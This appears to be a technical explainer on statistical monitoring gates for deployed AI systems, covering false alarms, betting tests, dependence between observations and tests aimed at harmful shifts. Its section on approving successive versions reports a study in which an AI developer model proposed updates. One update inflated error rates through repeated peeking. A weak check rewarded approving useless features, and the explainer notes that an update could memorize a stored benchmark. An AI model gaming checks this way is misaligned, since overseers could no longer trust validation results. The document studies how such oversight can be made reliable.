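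The wait for a false alarm still varies a lot. When Vovk and colleagues set the Shiryaev-Roberts threshold at a million, the average wait was 1.125 million steps, but a quarter of the alarms came before 320,000 steps. They suggest that operators who need a predictable schedule use a CUSUM with a threshold chosen for a fixed period. A threshold of 400,000 kept the chance of a false alarm below 1% over a million observations.

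Some operators may need to limit the chance of ever having a false pause, but without such long delays. Saha and Ramdas do this by dividing the initial wealth among bets that start at different times. Suppose the bet that starts at step s gets a share of 1/(s(s + 1)). These shares add up to 1, so Ville's inequality still applies. If the shift comes after 1,000 steps, the next bet starts with about a millionth of the initial wealth and takes about 835 steps to bring the wealth to 20. If the shift comes after a million steps, the next bet takes about 1,500, while the simple betting gate would need about a million. Saha and Ramdas use shares that shrink more slowly, but the delay still grows with the logarithm of the time before the shift.

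Their detectors don't require the operator to say in advance which distributions are normal. Without that information, limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm means that some real changes may never be detected. If the data change early, the stream may look as though it had always followed the new distribution, and the detector must avoid raising an alarm on most streams that never change.

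### Learning what to bet on

Since each bet comes before its outcome, a gate can also use past data to choose what to measure next. With an ordinary test, choosing the measurement after seeing the data would invalidate the p-value.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, had a language model read earlier observations and propose yes-or-no questions about what might have changed. A classifier then used the answers to separate older observations from newer ones, and its output determined the next bet. When the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%, the language model proposed the right question. This detector was the fastest in the comparison, apart from one that was given the direction of the shift in advance.

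The method needs a reference sample to calculate a fair bet. The researchers proved their bound on average run length only for reference samples that grow without limit, but in their experiments a reference sample of 30 observations was enough.

They also tested the detectors on clinical notes that an AI system drafts and doctors edit at the University of California, San Francisco. All the detectors that learned what to measure detected a known update to the system substantially faster than those with a fixed measurement. After the update, doctors less often restructured the drafts or deleted unnecessary content, and many rheumatologists reported that the notes had improved. A gate connected to these detectors would have paused the update even though many users preferred it. Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid such pauses by testing for a rise in the model's error rate instead of for any change.

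### Approving one version after another

Repeated checks cause a similar problem before release. If each unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing, developers who keep proposing such versions will almost certainly get one through eventually.

A betting test can reduce the cost of a single decision. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) uses one that updates its wealth with every new label on a model's output, so the operator can stop paying for labels once the wealth reaches 1/α. But a 5% limit on the risk of error in each decision doesn't limit the risk over a long series of decisions.

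*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) sets a limit on wrong approvals for the whole series. The paper studies two AI analysts, agents that run statistical tests and act on the results. One decided whether a test drug delivers its active substance in the same way as a reference drug. The other decided whether to launch a new feature in a shopping app. Each was allowed to approve a drug or feature wrongly at most 5% of the time.

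The language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer and proposed one update in each of ten rounds, with instructions to increase the analyst's power safely. The researchers ran each of five approval schemes 20 times:

- **No validation** deployed every update.
- **The improvement test** deployed an update if it clearly increased power.
- **The static benchmark** tested every update on the same stored set of simulated studies.
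- **Learn then Test** checked a fixed list of configurations once, before the first update.
- **Continual validation** tested each update on newly simulated studies.

In continual validation, the researchers fix the new version before they simulate any data. They then simulate studies in which the null hypothesis is true, and deploy the version only if an upper confidence bound on its error rate is at most 4.52% in every scenario. The chance of ever deploying a version with a higher error rate is at most 0.5%. They reserve 0.1% of this for uncertainty about the standard analysis they compare each version with, and divide the rest among the updates, with about 0.24% for the first and 0.0024% for the tenth. A validator can make up for such small shares by simulating more data, which a gate on live traffic can't do. The number of studies it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of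 updates.

The table shows how often each scheme deployed at least one version with an error rate above 5%.

| Scheme | Drug studies | App features |
|---|---|---|
| No validation | 100% of runs | 60% of runs |
| Improvement test | 100% | 95% |
| Static benchmark | 20% | 0% |
| Learn then Test | 0% | 0% |
| Continual validation | 0% | 0% |

For app features, the improvement test was worse than no check. One version deployed under this test had an error rate of 81.7%, while the highest rate without validation was 18.3%. The test rewarded analysts for approving more features, even useless ones, because doing so can increase power.

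The static benchmark worked for the app because all six updates that would have exceeded the limit did so in scenarios it covered. In the drug studies, the harmful updates exceeded the limit in scenarios the benchmark did not cover. Sun and colleagues also show that an update could in theory memorize the right decisions for the stored studies and still be wrong on every new one.

Learn then Test was safe but couldn't evaluate new decision rules, so it reached only 52% of the best power achievable with valid updates in the drug studies and 80% for the app. Continual validation reached 82% and 96%, respectively.

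Twenty runs without a failure are weak evidence on their own, since the true failure rate could still be about 14%. The 0.5% limit comes from a mathematical proof, which covers only the simulated scenarios and assumes that a version can't distinguish a simulated study from a real one. In drug-study scenarios outside the validation set, the error rate exceeded 5% in up to 24 of 690 cases, reaching at most 5.8%. The same method could limit other risks, such as a language model's rate of harmful answers, but the operator would need fresh, realistic test requests and a reliable way to judge the replies.

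In one run, the developer model proposed that the app analyst check its growing data every day, which raised the error rate to 17%. Continual validation rejected the update. The model then wrote a rule that allowed an early launch only if the p-value was very small and adjusted the threshold on the last day. The final version had an error rate of 4.3%.

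## What must be independent, and what happens when it is not?

The false-alarm rates calculated so far are valid only under four kinds of independence. Messages in a batch must be independent of one another, the batch must be independent of the reference sample, looks must be independent of one another, and the data that arrive after a pause must not depend on the pause itself. Few real deployments meet all these conditions. Some violations cause many extra false pauses, while others mainly make the gate worse at detecting shifts.

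### Messages in the same batch

Suppose a gate monitors the refusal rate in a batch of 10,000 messages, which come from 500 conversations of 20 messages each. In a conversation about weapons the model may refuse many messages, while in one about cooking it will probably refuse none. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between conversations. With m messages in each conversation, the variance of the average exceeds what independent messages would give by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

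design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The effective sample size is 10,000 / 2.9, or about 3,450, meaning the 10,000 messages carry as much information as about 3,450 independent ones.

If the reference sample has the same structure, the true standard error of the difference is √2.9, or 1.70, times the one from the usual formula. The gate's threshold of 1.96 standard errors is then only 1.15 true standard errors, and an unchanged system crosses it 25% of the time. If the test runs once a day, the gate makes 91 false pauses a year instead of 18. The next table shows the results for other correlations.

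| Correlation within a conversation | Effective sample size | False alarms at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 8,400 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 3,450 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 1,490 | 45% |
| 1 | 500 | 66% |

The correlation has to be measured because it varies widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers from language models to each of 120 prompts and found a correlation of 0.258 within prompts, so its 2,400 answers carried only as much information as 407 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance knowledge, each underlying rule produced about 45 questions with a correlation near 0.9. The test was therefore equivalent to about 130 independent questions, and accounting for this raised the margin of error on a model's score from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. By contrast, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that repeated prompts had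 almost no effect on votes from Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, because few prompts occurred more than once.

Asking an AI judge for several ratings of the same reply adds little information. According to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the model and prompt.

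Conversations also differ in length. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes the average length as a reasonable value for m, but the average is far too low when a few conversations are very long. Suppose 10 of the 500 conversations have 510 messages and the other 490 have 10. The average is still 20, but the exact formula replaces m with the sum of the squared lengths divided by the total number of messages, which is 265. The design effect is then 27.4 instead of 2.9, and the false-alarm rate is 71%. Real conversations can vary this widely. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) analyzed 202 conversations between people and language models that ranged from 5 to 507 exchanges.

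Kaur warns that an effective sample size is only an approximation. It corrects the variance, so it suits a test on averages better than an exact rare-event calculation such as the rule of three.

Requests from the same day can also act as one cluster. Suppose a model's long-run refusal rate stays at 2%, but the daily rate varies around it with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points because people ask about different things on different days. Even if the reference rate is known exactly, a nominal 5% test gives false alarms on 10% of days with 1,000 requests a day, 41% with 10,000, and 77% with 100,000. More data make the problem worse because the formula's standard error shrinks while the variation between days stays the same.

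### The batch and the reference sample

Dependence between the two samples often makes the difference between them vary less than the usual formula assumes. This can happen when the same users or prompts appear in both, because the samples then tend to rise and fall together.

Suppose an operator gives two versions of a model the same prompts, and the scores of the two replies to a prompt have a correlation of 0.5. A test for independent samples, set to a 5% false-alarm rate, then rejects an unchanged version only 0.6% of the time. It also detects a shift of 1.4 standard errors, as calculated by the independent-samples formula, only 21% of the time. A paired test, which uses the difference between the two scores for each prompt, has the intended 5% false-alarm rate and detects the same shift 51% of the time. *Who Gets Named* notes that in its own data, clustering by prompt makes comparisons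 between groups of prompts less precise but comparisons between models that answered the same prompts more precise, so applying the design effect to the comparisons between models would correct in the wrong direction.

A different problem arises if the operator uses the model's training data as the reference. Models are often more confident about examples they were trained on, so their outputs on new data can look different even when the inputs come from the same distribution. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2023) advises using a reference set separate from the training data whenever the test uses the model's outputs.

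### One look and the next

When a gate reuses one stored reference sample, the same sampling error affects every look. Suppose the reference and each batch contain the same number of independent observations, and alpha is 0.05. If the reference mean is two standard errors from the true mean, the gate raises a false alarm at 22% of looks. If the reference mean equals the true mean, the rate is 0.6%.

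The false-alarm rate is still 5% when averaged over all the reference samples the operator might have drawn, but the operator has only one. By the same calculation, half of all such gates have a false-alarm rate below 1.8%, and about a quarter have one above 5%. The average wait for a false alarm rises from 20 looks to about 72 because a few gates with very accurate references run for an extremely long time without one, so the average is a poor guide to any particular gate.

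The shared reference also weakens the rule that requires two rejections in a row. After one false alarm, the next test has about an 18% chance of also rejecting, instead of 5%, because the first alarm makes it more likely that the reference sample is unrepresentative.

Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, showed the same problem for a CUSUM. They chose a threshold that would give an average of 100 observations before a false alarm if the normal mean were known exactly. When they estimated the mean from past data, the average wait depended substantially on which data they had, even with 1,000 past observations. Adjusting the threshold to bring the overall average back to 100 made short waits more common, because a few very long waits had pulled the average up.

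To correct for error in the reference sample, Gandy and Kvaløy resample it many times, with replacement, and measure how much the required threshold varies. The operator then picks a threshold high enough that about 90% of gates set this way would meet the target. Gandy and Kvaløy found that this slowed detection only modestly. The method still assumes that the new observations are independent. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) likewise recommends stating how often a gate may fall short of a minimum average run length, instead of giving only the mean.

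The simplest remedy is a larger reference sample. When it is ten times the size of a batch, the rate is 4% if the reference mean is exact and 8% if the mean is off by two standard errors.

Successive tests are also dependent when a gate tests a sliding window of recent data. Cobb and Van Looveren note that if one test does not reject, the next probably won't either. Operators who apply the threshold for a single test therefore get far fewer false alarms than they allowed for, but they lose power without knowing it. Setting the threshold by simulation, as Cobb and colleagues did, avoids this.

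### The gate's actions and later data

A deployed model can change the outcomes used to evaluate it. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients as likely to develop a serious infection, and 60 of them would do so without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent half of the infections. Only 30 flagged patients fall ill, so the model appears to be right 30% of the time instead of 60%. A gate based on this figure would withdraw the model because doctors had used its predictions to prevent infections. If the model kept making predictions that doctors couldn't see, its accuracy would appear to recover, and the gate might put it back into use and then withdraw it again.

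*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes how such feedback loops change the statistical properties of later data. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) calls them a major source of bias in measuring an algorithm's standalone performance. The paper used simulations to compare six monitoring procedures, which combined three measures of performance with two sources of data: ordinary records and data from deliberate interventions. An intervention could hide the model's warnings from a random group of doctors. This breaks the loop, but some patients may miss a useful warning, and changes take longer to detect in the smaller group. Resampling the ordinary records cannot break the loop, because those records don't show what would have happened without the warnings.

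### Alarms on every real stream

*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) tested a gate that faced several of these problems at once. Three large forecasting models each predicted the next 96 values in a data stream, and a small adapter learned from recent errors and corrected the forecasts. A conformal test martingale, the betting method from the previous section, monitored the adapter's errors with alpha at 0.05. When the martingale raised an alarm, the adapter learned faster and discarded part of what it had learned about its own uncertainty.

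Han and Qu first fed the gate exchangeable artificial scores, and at most 1 of 60 runs raised an alarm. Nothing suggested a fault in the program. Sixty runs are too few to establish a precise rate, however, since one alarm is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 8%.

They then replayed five real streams, including weather, electricity use and traffic, without adding any errors or shifts. They ran three versions of the gate three times each on every combination of model and stream. All 135 runs raised at least one alarm, whereas with a valid 5% limit no more than about seven would be expected to. Runs raised between 18 and 1,340 alarms each. One version never applied the main response to an alarm, so that response was not needed to produce the alarms.

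Some of these alarms may be correct, because the weather does change and Han and Qu did not claim that the streams were stable. They also ran the complete system on artificial data with a fixed pattern, random noise and no drift, where any alarm would be false. Each of the 60 runs raised 33 to 42 alarms.

On the weather stream, the alarms made the forecasts worse. During a short period of large forecast errors, the gate raised an alarm every 5 to 10 steps, so the adapter never returned to normal. With one forecasting model, the peak squared error was 12 times as large as without the gate. With the other two, the errors grew so much that a safeguard ended all six runs, which had never happened to the adapter without a gate.

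Most of the damage came from discarding the adapter's estimate of its uncertainty. When the researchers switched on only that part of the response, the same six runs failed. The failures also depended on the adapter seeing all 96 correct values immediately, which is unrealistic. When it had to wait 96 steps for them, no run failed, but the final error was still 1.4 to 2.4 times as large as without the gate. A gate that only paused the system would not have damaged the forecasts this way, but it would have paused every system repeatedly.

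Changing the betting method did not help. Han and Qu replayed the same streams through two e-detectors, and both raised alarms in all 135 runs, even at a threshold of 100,000.

### Where the dependence came from

Han, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the alarms to several causes in *The Premise Is the Problem*, including overlap between forecasts. A forecast made now covers the next 96 values and one made a step later covers 95 of the same values, so one unusual value affects 96 successive scores. If the errors in single values are independent, the correlation between scores k steps apart is (96 − k)/96. An operator who plots a seven-day average every day creates the same kind of dependence, since neighboring averages share six days.

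To isolate this effect, the researchers generated artificial streams in which each forecast had its own fresh noise, and others in which successive forecasts shared noise, as real ones do. Everything else was the same, and the scores used the true distribution, so no learning was involved. Over 20,000 steps, the martingale's wealth crossed the alarm threshold in 2 or 3 of 60 runs with fresh noise and in 58 or 59 of 60 with shared noise.

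Another cause was the adapter's own learning. In the drift-free simulation, scores rose as the adapter gradually improved its estimate of how noisy the data were, and the gate flagged the rise as a shift. When the adapter started with the right estimate, only 2 of 60 runs raised an alarm, and after a longer warm-up none did. On the real streams, however, all 45 runs still raised alarms with the estimate fixed.

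Much of the dependence was already in the real data. Even without an adapter, the original forecasting models' errors crossed the threshold in all 45 runs, or in 39 when the errors were scaled by their recent size. Errors tend to persist because whatever makes one forecast wrong often makes the next one wrong too.

Adaptation also hid real changes. When Han and colleagues added a large, lasting shift, the adapter adjusted to it within 96 steps and its errors returned to normal. A detector that monitored these errors raised no alarm in any of 45 runs within 960 steps. The same detector detected the shift in 28 runs when it monitored the original model's errors, and it raised no alarm on the matching streams without a shift. An operator whose system keeps learning could therefore run a frozen copy beside it and test the copy's errors.

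One fix is to test only scores far enough apart that their forecasts don't overlap. In the artificial streams with the true distribution, testing every 96th score restores the guarantee. On real streams, Han and colleagues compared equal numbers of consecutive and spaced scores. Consecutive scores crossed the threshold in 63% to 67% of cases, while scores 96 steps apart crossed it in 3% to 4%. On Weather, the spaced scores still crossed in 13% to 19% of cases because the errors persisted beyond the overlap.

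The drawback is that the gate takes 96 times fewer looks, so a brief fault could begin and end between two of them. The gate can still catch a large, lasting shift. In a live test, the spaced detector did so in 43 of 45 runs, with a median delay of 405 or 501 steps depending on when the correct values arrived. It also raised alarms in 8 of 45 runs without a shift.

### One message per conversation or user

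An operator can remove the dependence within conversations by sampling one message from each. If there are plenty of conversations, this does not weaken the test, because 10,000 messages from 10,000 conversations are better than 10,000 from 500.

With only 500 conversations, the test loses a lot of power. The table gives the smallest rise from a 2% refusal rate that a test with alpha at 0.05 would detect 80% of the time, when both samples have the same structure and the correlation is 0.1.

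| Messages in each sample | Effective sample size | Smallest rise detected |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from 10,000 conversations | 10,000 | 2% to 2.6% |
| 10,000 from 500 conversations, with a corrected standard error | 3,450 | 2% to 3.1% |
| 500, one from each conversation | 500 | 2% to 5.3% |

When people have to check the messages, sampling a few from each conversation works well. Five messages from each of the 500 conversations have an effective sample size of about 1,790, roughly half that of the full batch, and reviewers only have to check a quarter as many messages.

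This repair does not remove the dependence between conversations by the same user. In one set of chat logs that *RAW* (2026) examined, 92.9% of 36,410 conversations came from an internet address with more than one conversation in the set, and users often resubmitted nearly identical prompts. Sampling one message per user would help more, but someone who sends a thousand messages would then count no more than someone who sends one. This changes what the gate measures and makes a fault that mainly affects heavy users harder to detect. Neither form of sampling removes the variation between days.

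### Shuffling whole conversations or blocks of time

An ordinary permutation test shuffles individual messages between the batch and the reference sample. This breaks up conversations, so the shuffled samples vary too little and the p-value is too small. *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* makes the related point that a test that is exact for independent data can be invalid for dependent data, no matter how large the sample is.

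*Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) addresses dependence by dividing the test statistic by a standard error that accounts for it.

In *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014) applied an ordinary permutation test based on maximum mean discrepancy to pairs of samples with the same distribution, at a nominal level of 5%. The test wrongly rejected 4% of the time when observations were independent, 68% of the time when each observation in both samples depended on the one before, and at least 96% of the time on artificial sounds.

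The operator can instead shuffle whole conversations. If the batch and the reference each contain 500 conversations, the software randomly assigns 500 of the 1,000 to each side and recomputes the statistic. This keeps nearly all the information in the 3,450 effective messages, although the test has less power than the uncorrected one appeared to have.

Schessl tested a similar fix on correlations between measurements and labels within conversations. In simulations with no real relationship, tests that treated every exchange as independent falsely found one up to 70.6% of the time. A procedure that resampled whole conversations and corrected for dependence between successive exchanges did so at most 6.2% of the time. In the real data, it confirmed only 35 of 65 apparently significant results.

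Whole conversations are the right unit only if they are independent. Schessl's data came from four users, one of whom contributed 79.1% of the exchanges. The data therefore carry only as much information about differences between users as at most about 1.6 users contributing equally would, and shuffling cannot fix this. Methods that correct the standard error also need many clusters. *GYROval* (2026) cites a usual minimum of about 50 and warns that with 11 to 20 clusters, a nominal 5% test rejects 8% to 12% of the time.

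Shuffling whole days would also account for variation between days, but it requires many days. Comparing today with 30 reference days allows only 31 arrangements, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/31, or about 0.032, and the gate could never trigger at an alpha of 0.01.

For a continuous stream with no natural groups, Chwialkowski and colleagues proposed the wild bootstrap, which multiplies the terms of the statistic by random numbers that change slowly over time. Neighboring observations get similar multipliers, which preserves the dependence between them. The best version reduced the 68% false-alarm rate to 6%. On the sounds, the false-alarm rate was still 11% to 15%, and power rose from 60% with the smallest samples to 99.5% with samples three times as large. The method assumes that observations further apart in time are less dependent and that the stream has no lasting trends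 or cycles.

### Allowing a range of normal behavior

Another repair is to change the null hypothesis, so that the gate tests whether the system has stayed within limits the operator considers normal, rather than whether the distribution is exactly the same.

Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, built betting tests for this purpose. At each step, the operator's model gives a range of permitted probabilities for the next observation, which may depend on all earlier observations. The gate may only place bets that make no profit on average under any permitted probability. Its wealth then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 while the system stays within these ranges. The observations don't have to be exchangeable, and the probabilities may keep changing.

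Suppose an operator accepts any refusal rate up to 2.5%. For each request, the gate multiplies its wealth by 1.6 if the model refuses and by about 0.985 if it doesn't. At a rate of 2.5%, these bets leave the expected wealth unchanged, and at any lower rate they reduce it. If the rate rises to 4%, the wealth reaches 20 after about 765 requests. A gate with a 2% limit could place stronger bets and would need about 380. For a rise to 3%, the best bets need about 6,200 requests with the 2.5% limit and 1,350 with the 2% limit. A rise to 2.4% is within the operator's limit, so the gate will probably never detect it.

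The limits must also account for dependence between requests. If the model has just refused a request and the same user rephrases it, the chance of another refusal may be 50%, far above the permitted 2.5%, so the guarantee no longer holds. The operator could permit a higher rate for users whose requests the model recently refused, or use only one request from each user.

In simulations of simple systems, such as an agent moving on a grid, Kurečka and colleagues found false-alarm rates below 5% in all 148 cases where the system stayed within its limits. The choice of bets strongly affected how often the gates detected real changes. Of the runs in which a gate given the true change raised an alarm, their main method missed 5.0%, while two earlier approaches missed 15.8% and 21.5%. In one example, an agent moved along a line while wind pushed it to the right at every position. A gate that learned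 about each position separately took about 2,100 steps to detect the wind, while one that used the agent's coordinates to combine evidence across positions took about 350.

Cobb and Van Looveren suggest a related approach for two-sample tests. In their example, a clinic uses a model to identify skin lesions, and patients of different ages tend to come at different times of day. The gate ignores any difference that the patients' ages can explain. It can then test for a faulty camera without raising an alarm every morning, but it will not detect a change in the patients' ages. The test also requires the patients to be independent of one another given their ages.

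### Replaying quiet periods

An operator can also measure the false-alarm rate directly by running the gate on past periods with no known problems. The replay should keep the data in their original order, because random batches like those in Singh's simulation contain no clustering. Han and Qu's gate raised almost no alarms on random scores but raised alarms in every run on real ones.

The same records can set the threshold. Suppose the operator has the refusal rates from 100 normal days and pauses the system when a new day's rate is higher than all of them. If the days are exchangeable, a new normal day has a 1/101 chance of triggering a pause, which works out to about 3.6 false pauses a year. Messages within a day can depend on each other in any way, because the gate compares whole days.

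In the earlier example, where the daily rate has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, this gate with 10,000 requests a day would have an 80% chance of catching a rise from 2% to about 3.1% on the first day. If the requests were independent and the normal rate were known, a gate with a similar false-alarm rate could catch a rise to about 2.5% with the same probability. Larger batches would hardly help, because even with unlimited requests the rate would have to reach about 3.0% for the same chance of detection. The operator also can't set a much stricter limit from only 100 days of data. Reducing false pauses to one a year by this method would require a full year of quiet days.

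The quiet days must also resemble the days on which the gate will run, as Leong's false alarms on mixed traffic showed. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a detector's reference data came from a single level of demand. Among 45 periods without a fault, it raised no alarms in the 15 at that level and 29 in the 30 at other levels. That is a false-alarm rate of 64% if every alarm without a fault counts as false, but the detector was correctly responding to a difference in demand. An operator who used those 30 periods to set the threshold would have made the gate miss the changes it was built to detect.

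## Does a detected shift mean the system has become dangerous?

A detected shift can be harmless. Suppose a language model refused 5.0% of a million requests in the reference period and 5.1% of a million this month. The difference is about 3.2 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.001, so a gate with alpha at 0.01 pauses the model. But the 95% confidence interval for the rise is 0.04 to 0.16 percentage points, and few users would notice a change that small. If the same two rates came from samples of 10,000 requests each, the p-value would be about 0.75.

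A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce it, and practically significant if it is large enough to matter. Whether an increase of 0.1 percentage points matters depends on what the gate counts, which the p-value does not reflect. An extra 1,000 refusals per million requests is a nuisance, but an extra 1,000 sets of working instructions for making a poison could be a disaster.

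A system can also become dangerous while the data the gate monitors stay the same. Suppose a hospital model chooses antibiotics from patients' symptoms and blood tests, and 90% of its choices work. Then a resistant strain spreads that causes the same symptoms and test results. The model makes the same choices with the same confidence, but now only 70% of them work. This is concept drift, so a gate that monitors inputs or outputs still rejects in only 5% of its tests, however large the batches.

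### Alarms in a system without faults

An alarm can also be correct when nothing is wrong with the system. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, mentioned earlier for its 64% alarm rate, studied a simulated system that chooses actions according to the time, its inventory and the state of the market. The reference data came from the middle of three demand levels. Alarms occurred in all 15 fault-free periods at the low level, 14 of 15 at the high level and none of the 15 at the middle level.

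False alarms could occur only at the middle level, because only the data there had the same distribution as the reference sample. The alarms at the other two levels are evidence of the detector's power. The detector raised no alarms in the 15 periods at the middle level, but this is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 18%.

In a separate measurement of false alarms, the check wrongly reported a fault in none of 20 components. This puts the upper limit on the error rate at 13.9%, below the 20% the researchers had agreed to accept. They also planted faults that affected different shares of a component's normal activity, and the check found none of the faults at about 15% and all of them at 95%. For 17 of 72 combinations of component and demand level, the system produced too little data for a comparison, so the researchers recorded them as "not evaluated". A gate that pauses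 only when its test finds a significant difference would have let all 17 through.

### Testing for lost performance

Dolin and colleagues propose separate tests for shift and for harm. The null hypothesis of the shift test is that the two distributions are equal. The null hypothesis of the performance test is

M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

where M₀ is the model's performance in the reference period, M₁ is its performance now, and τ is the largest fall that the operator will tolerate. If the model was right 90% of the time and τ is 2 percentage points, a rise to 95% or a fall to 89% is consistent with the null hypothesis, however large the samples are.

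A tolerance makes harm just beyond the limit harder to detect. A one-sided test with no tolerance needs about 1,400 labelled cases in each sample to detect a fall from 90% to 87%, with alpha at 0.05 and a power of 0.8. With a tolerance of 2 points, it needs about 12,600, because it has to distinguish a fall of 3 points from a fall of 2, and detecting a difference one-third as large takes nine times as much data.

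The tolerance also has to suit the harm. If 0.1% of a chatbot's replies are dangerous, a tolerance of 5 percentage points would allow that rate to rise to 5.1%, which is 51 times as high. A relative tolerance, such as a 20% increase in the rate, makes more sense for rare harms but requires far more data. Losses within the tolerance can also add up, so ten updates that each lower accuracy by 1 point lower it by 10 points in total. Dolin and colleagues also describe a test against a fixed minimum, such as 85% accuracy, which limits the total loss.

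In this scheme, the gate runs the shift test first, and runs the performance test, which needs labels, only if the shift test rejects. With daily shift tests at a significance level of 0.05, staff would have to label a batch for an unchanged system about 18 times a year instead of 365.

But if the first test misses a harmful shift, the second never runs. If the shift test has a power of 0.5 and the performance test a power of 0.8, and their results are independent, the gate detects the harm at only 40% of looks. In the antibiotic example, a shift test on inputs would start the performance test at only 5% of looks, even though that test would easily detect the fall to 70%. Dolin and colleagues include a first-stage test for concept drift, but it requires labels, and an operator who has those labels can test performance directly. It would be safer to label a small random sample on a fixed schedule,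 whatever the result of the shift test.

An overall performance test can miss harm to a minority if accuracy improves for everyone else. Similarly, a test on the overall refusal rate can miss a rise in refusals of French requests. To catch such changes, Dolin and colleagues suggest testing patients' characteristics jointly with whether each prediction was correct. This test's null hypothesis is again that nothing has changed, so a harmless change in patients' ages could also trigger it.

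### Five tests aimed at harm

Several research groups have developed tests that allow for some harmless change. The starting point was Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for a rise in a deployed model's error rate. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of labels that test needs. Richter and colleagues compare scores for a language model's behavior. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) and *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) present methods meant to detect lost accuracy without labels for the new data.

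| Test | Null hypothesis | True labels for new data | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | The error rate has risen by no more than the tolerance | Yes, but they may arrive late | Limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm |
| Richter and colleagues | Behavior scores differ by no more than the tolerance | None, but every reply needs a score | Limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm |
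| Pouget and colleagues | Accuracy has fallen by more than the margin | None, except to check the accuracy estimates | Limits the chance of wrongly clearing a model, if the errors in the accuracy estimates are known |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Plausible versions of the model disagree no more than before | None | Keeps false alarms close to alpha at each look, for an idealized version |
| Zhang and colleagues | The error rate has risen by no more than the tolerance | A few at every step | Limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm |

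### Tracking the error rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate in the reference period and a lower bound on the error rate since deployment. The gate raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. As with a betting test, the guarantee holds no matter how often the operator checks.

A simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas shows why the direction of a shift matters. A classifier sorts cases into two overlapping groups, A and B, and the distributions they used imply that it misclassifies about 33% of group A and 6% of group B. Group A makes up 25% of the reference cases, so the overall error rate is 12.7%. The error rate falls to 8.7% if group A's share drops to 10%, and rises to 26% if its share grows to 75%. A shift test could detect either change, but if the tolerance is a 5-percentage-point increase in the error rate,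 the shift is harmful only when group A's share exceeds about 44%.

People can't always judge by eye which shifts are harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean handwritten digits, then tested it on digits that were blurred, covered with a zigzag or moved within the frame. Of these changes, only movement consistently raised the error rate beyond the 10% tolerance, although it arguably looks the mildest to a person.

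If the data keep drifting, the guarantee applies to the average error rate since deployment began, which can hide a recent deterioration. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 100 days and then jumps to 20%. The average takes another 100 days to reach 15%, so with a tolerance of 5 points the null hypothesis stays true until then. To react sooner, the operator can start a new test at every step and pause the system when any of them rejects. This no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but it still guarantees a minimum average time before one occurs.

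### Scoring behavior

A chatbot's error rate is harder to define, because many replies to a request may be acceptable. Richter and colleagues therefore compare the scores of two versions' replies to the same prompts. A small neural network learns from earlier scores how the versions differ, then bets on the next pair of scores. The distance between the versions is the largest gap between a network's average outputs for the two sets of scores that any network of the permitted kind could produce.

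To allow a distance of up to ε, the test divides the wealth by e^ε after every bet. When the distance is at most ε, each bet multiplies the wealth by at most 1 + ε on average before the division. Since 1 + ε is never more than e^ε, the expected wealth cannot grow.

Richter and colleagues first tested the method with no tolerance, on three language models whose safety training they had removed. For Llama 3, the method detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. The false alarm rate on unchanged models stayed below 5%.

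They then based tolerances on changes that an operator might accept. Changing the settings that control the randomness of Llama 3's replies gave a distance of 0.0038. With that distance as the tolerance, the test detected all five versions that had been further trained on tasks unrelated to toxicity. These versions had become more toxic on average, and one trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes was more toxic than a version trained to refuse less.

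One translation experiment tested for a shift from Llama 3 to Aya-23-8B, a model built for multiple languages. The tolerance was 0.0072, the distance produced by adding worked examples to the prompt. The test raised an alarm in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 samples. But Aya's translations were much better, averaging 0.297 on a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 0.168 for Llama 3, so a gate that paused on this alarm would have blocked an improvement. An operator who wants to stop harm should test only for changes in the harmful direction.

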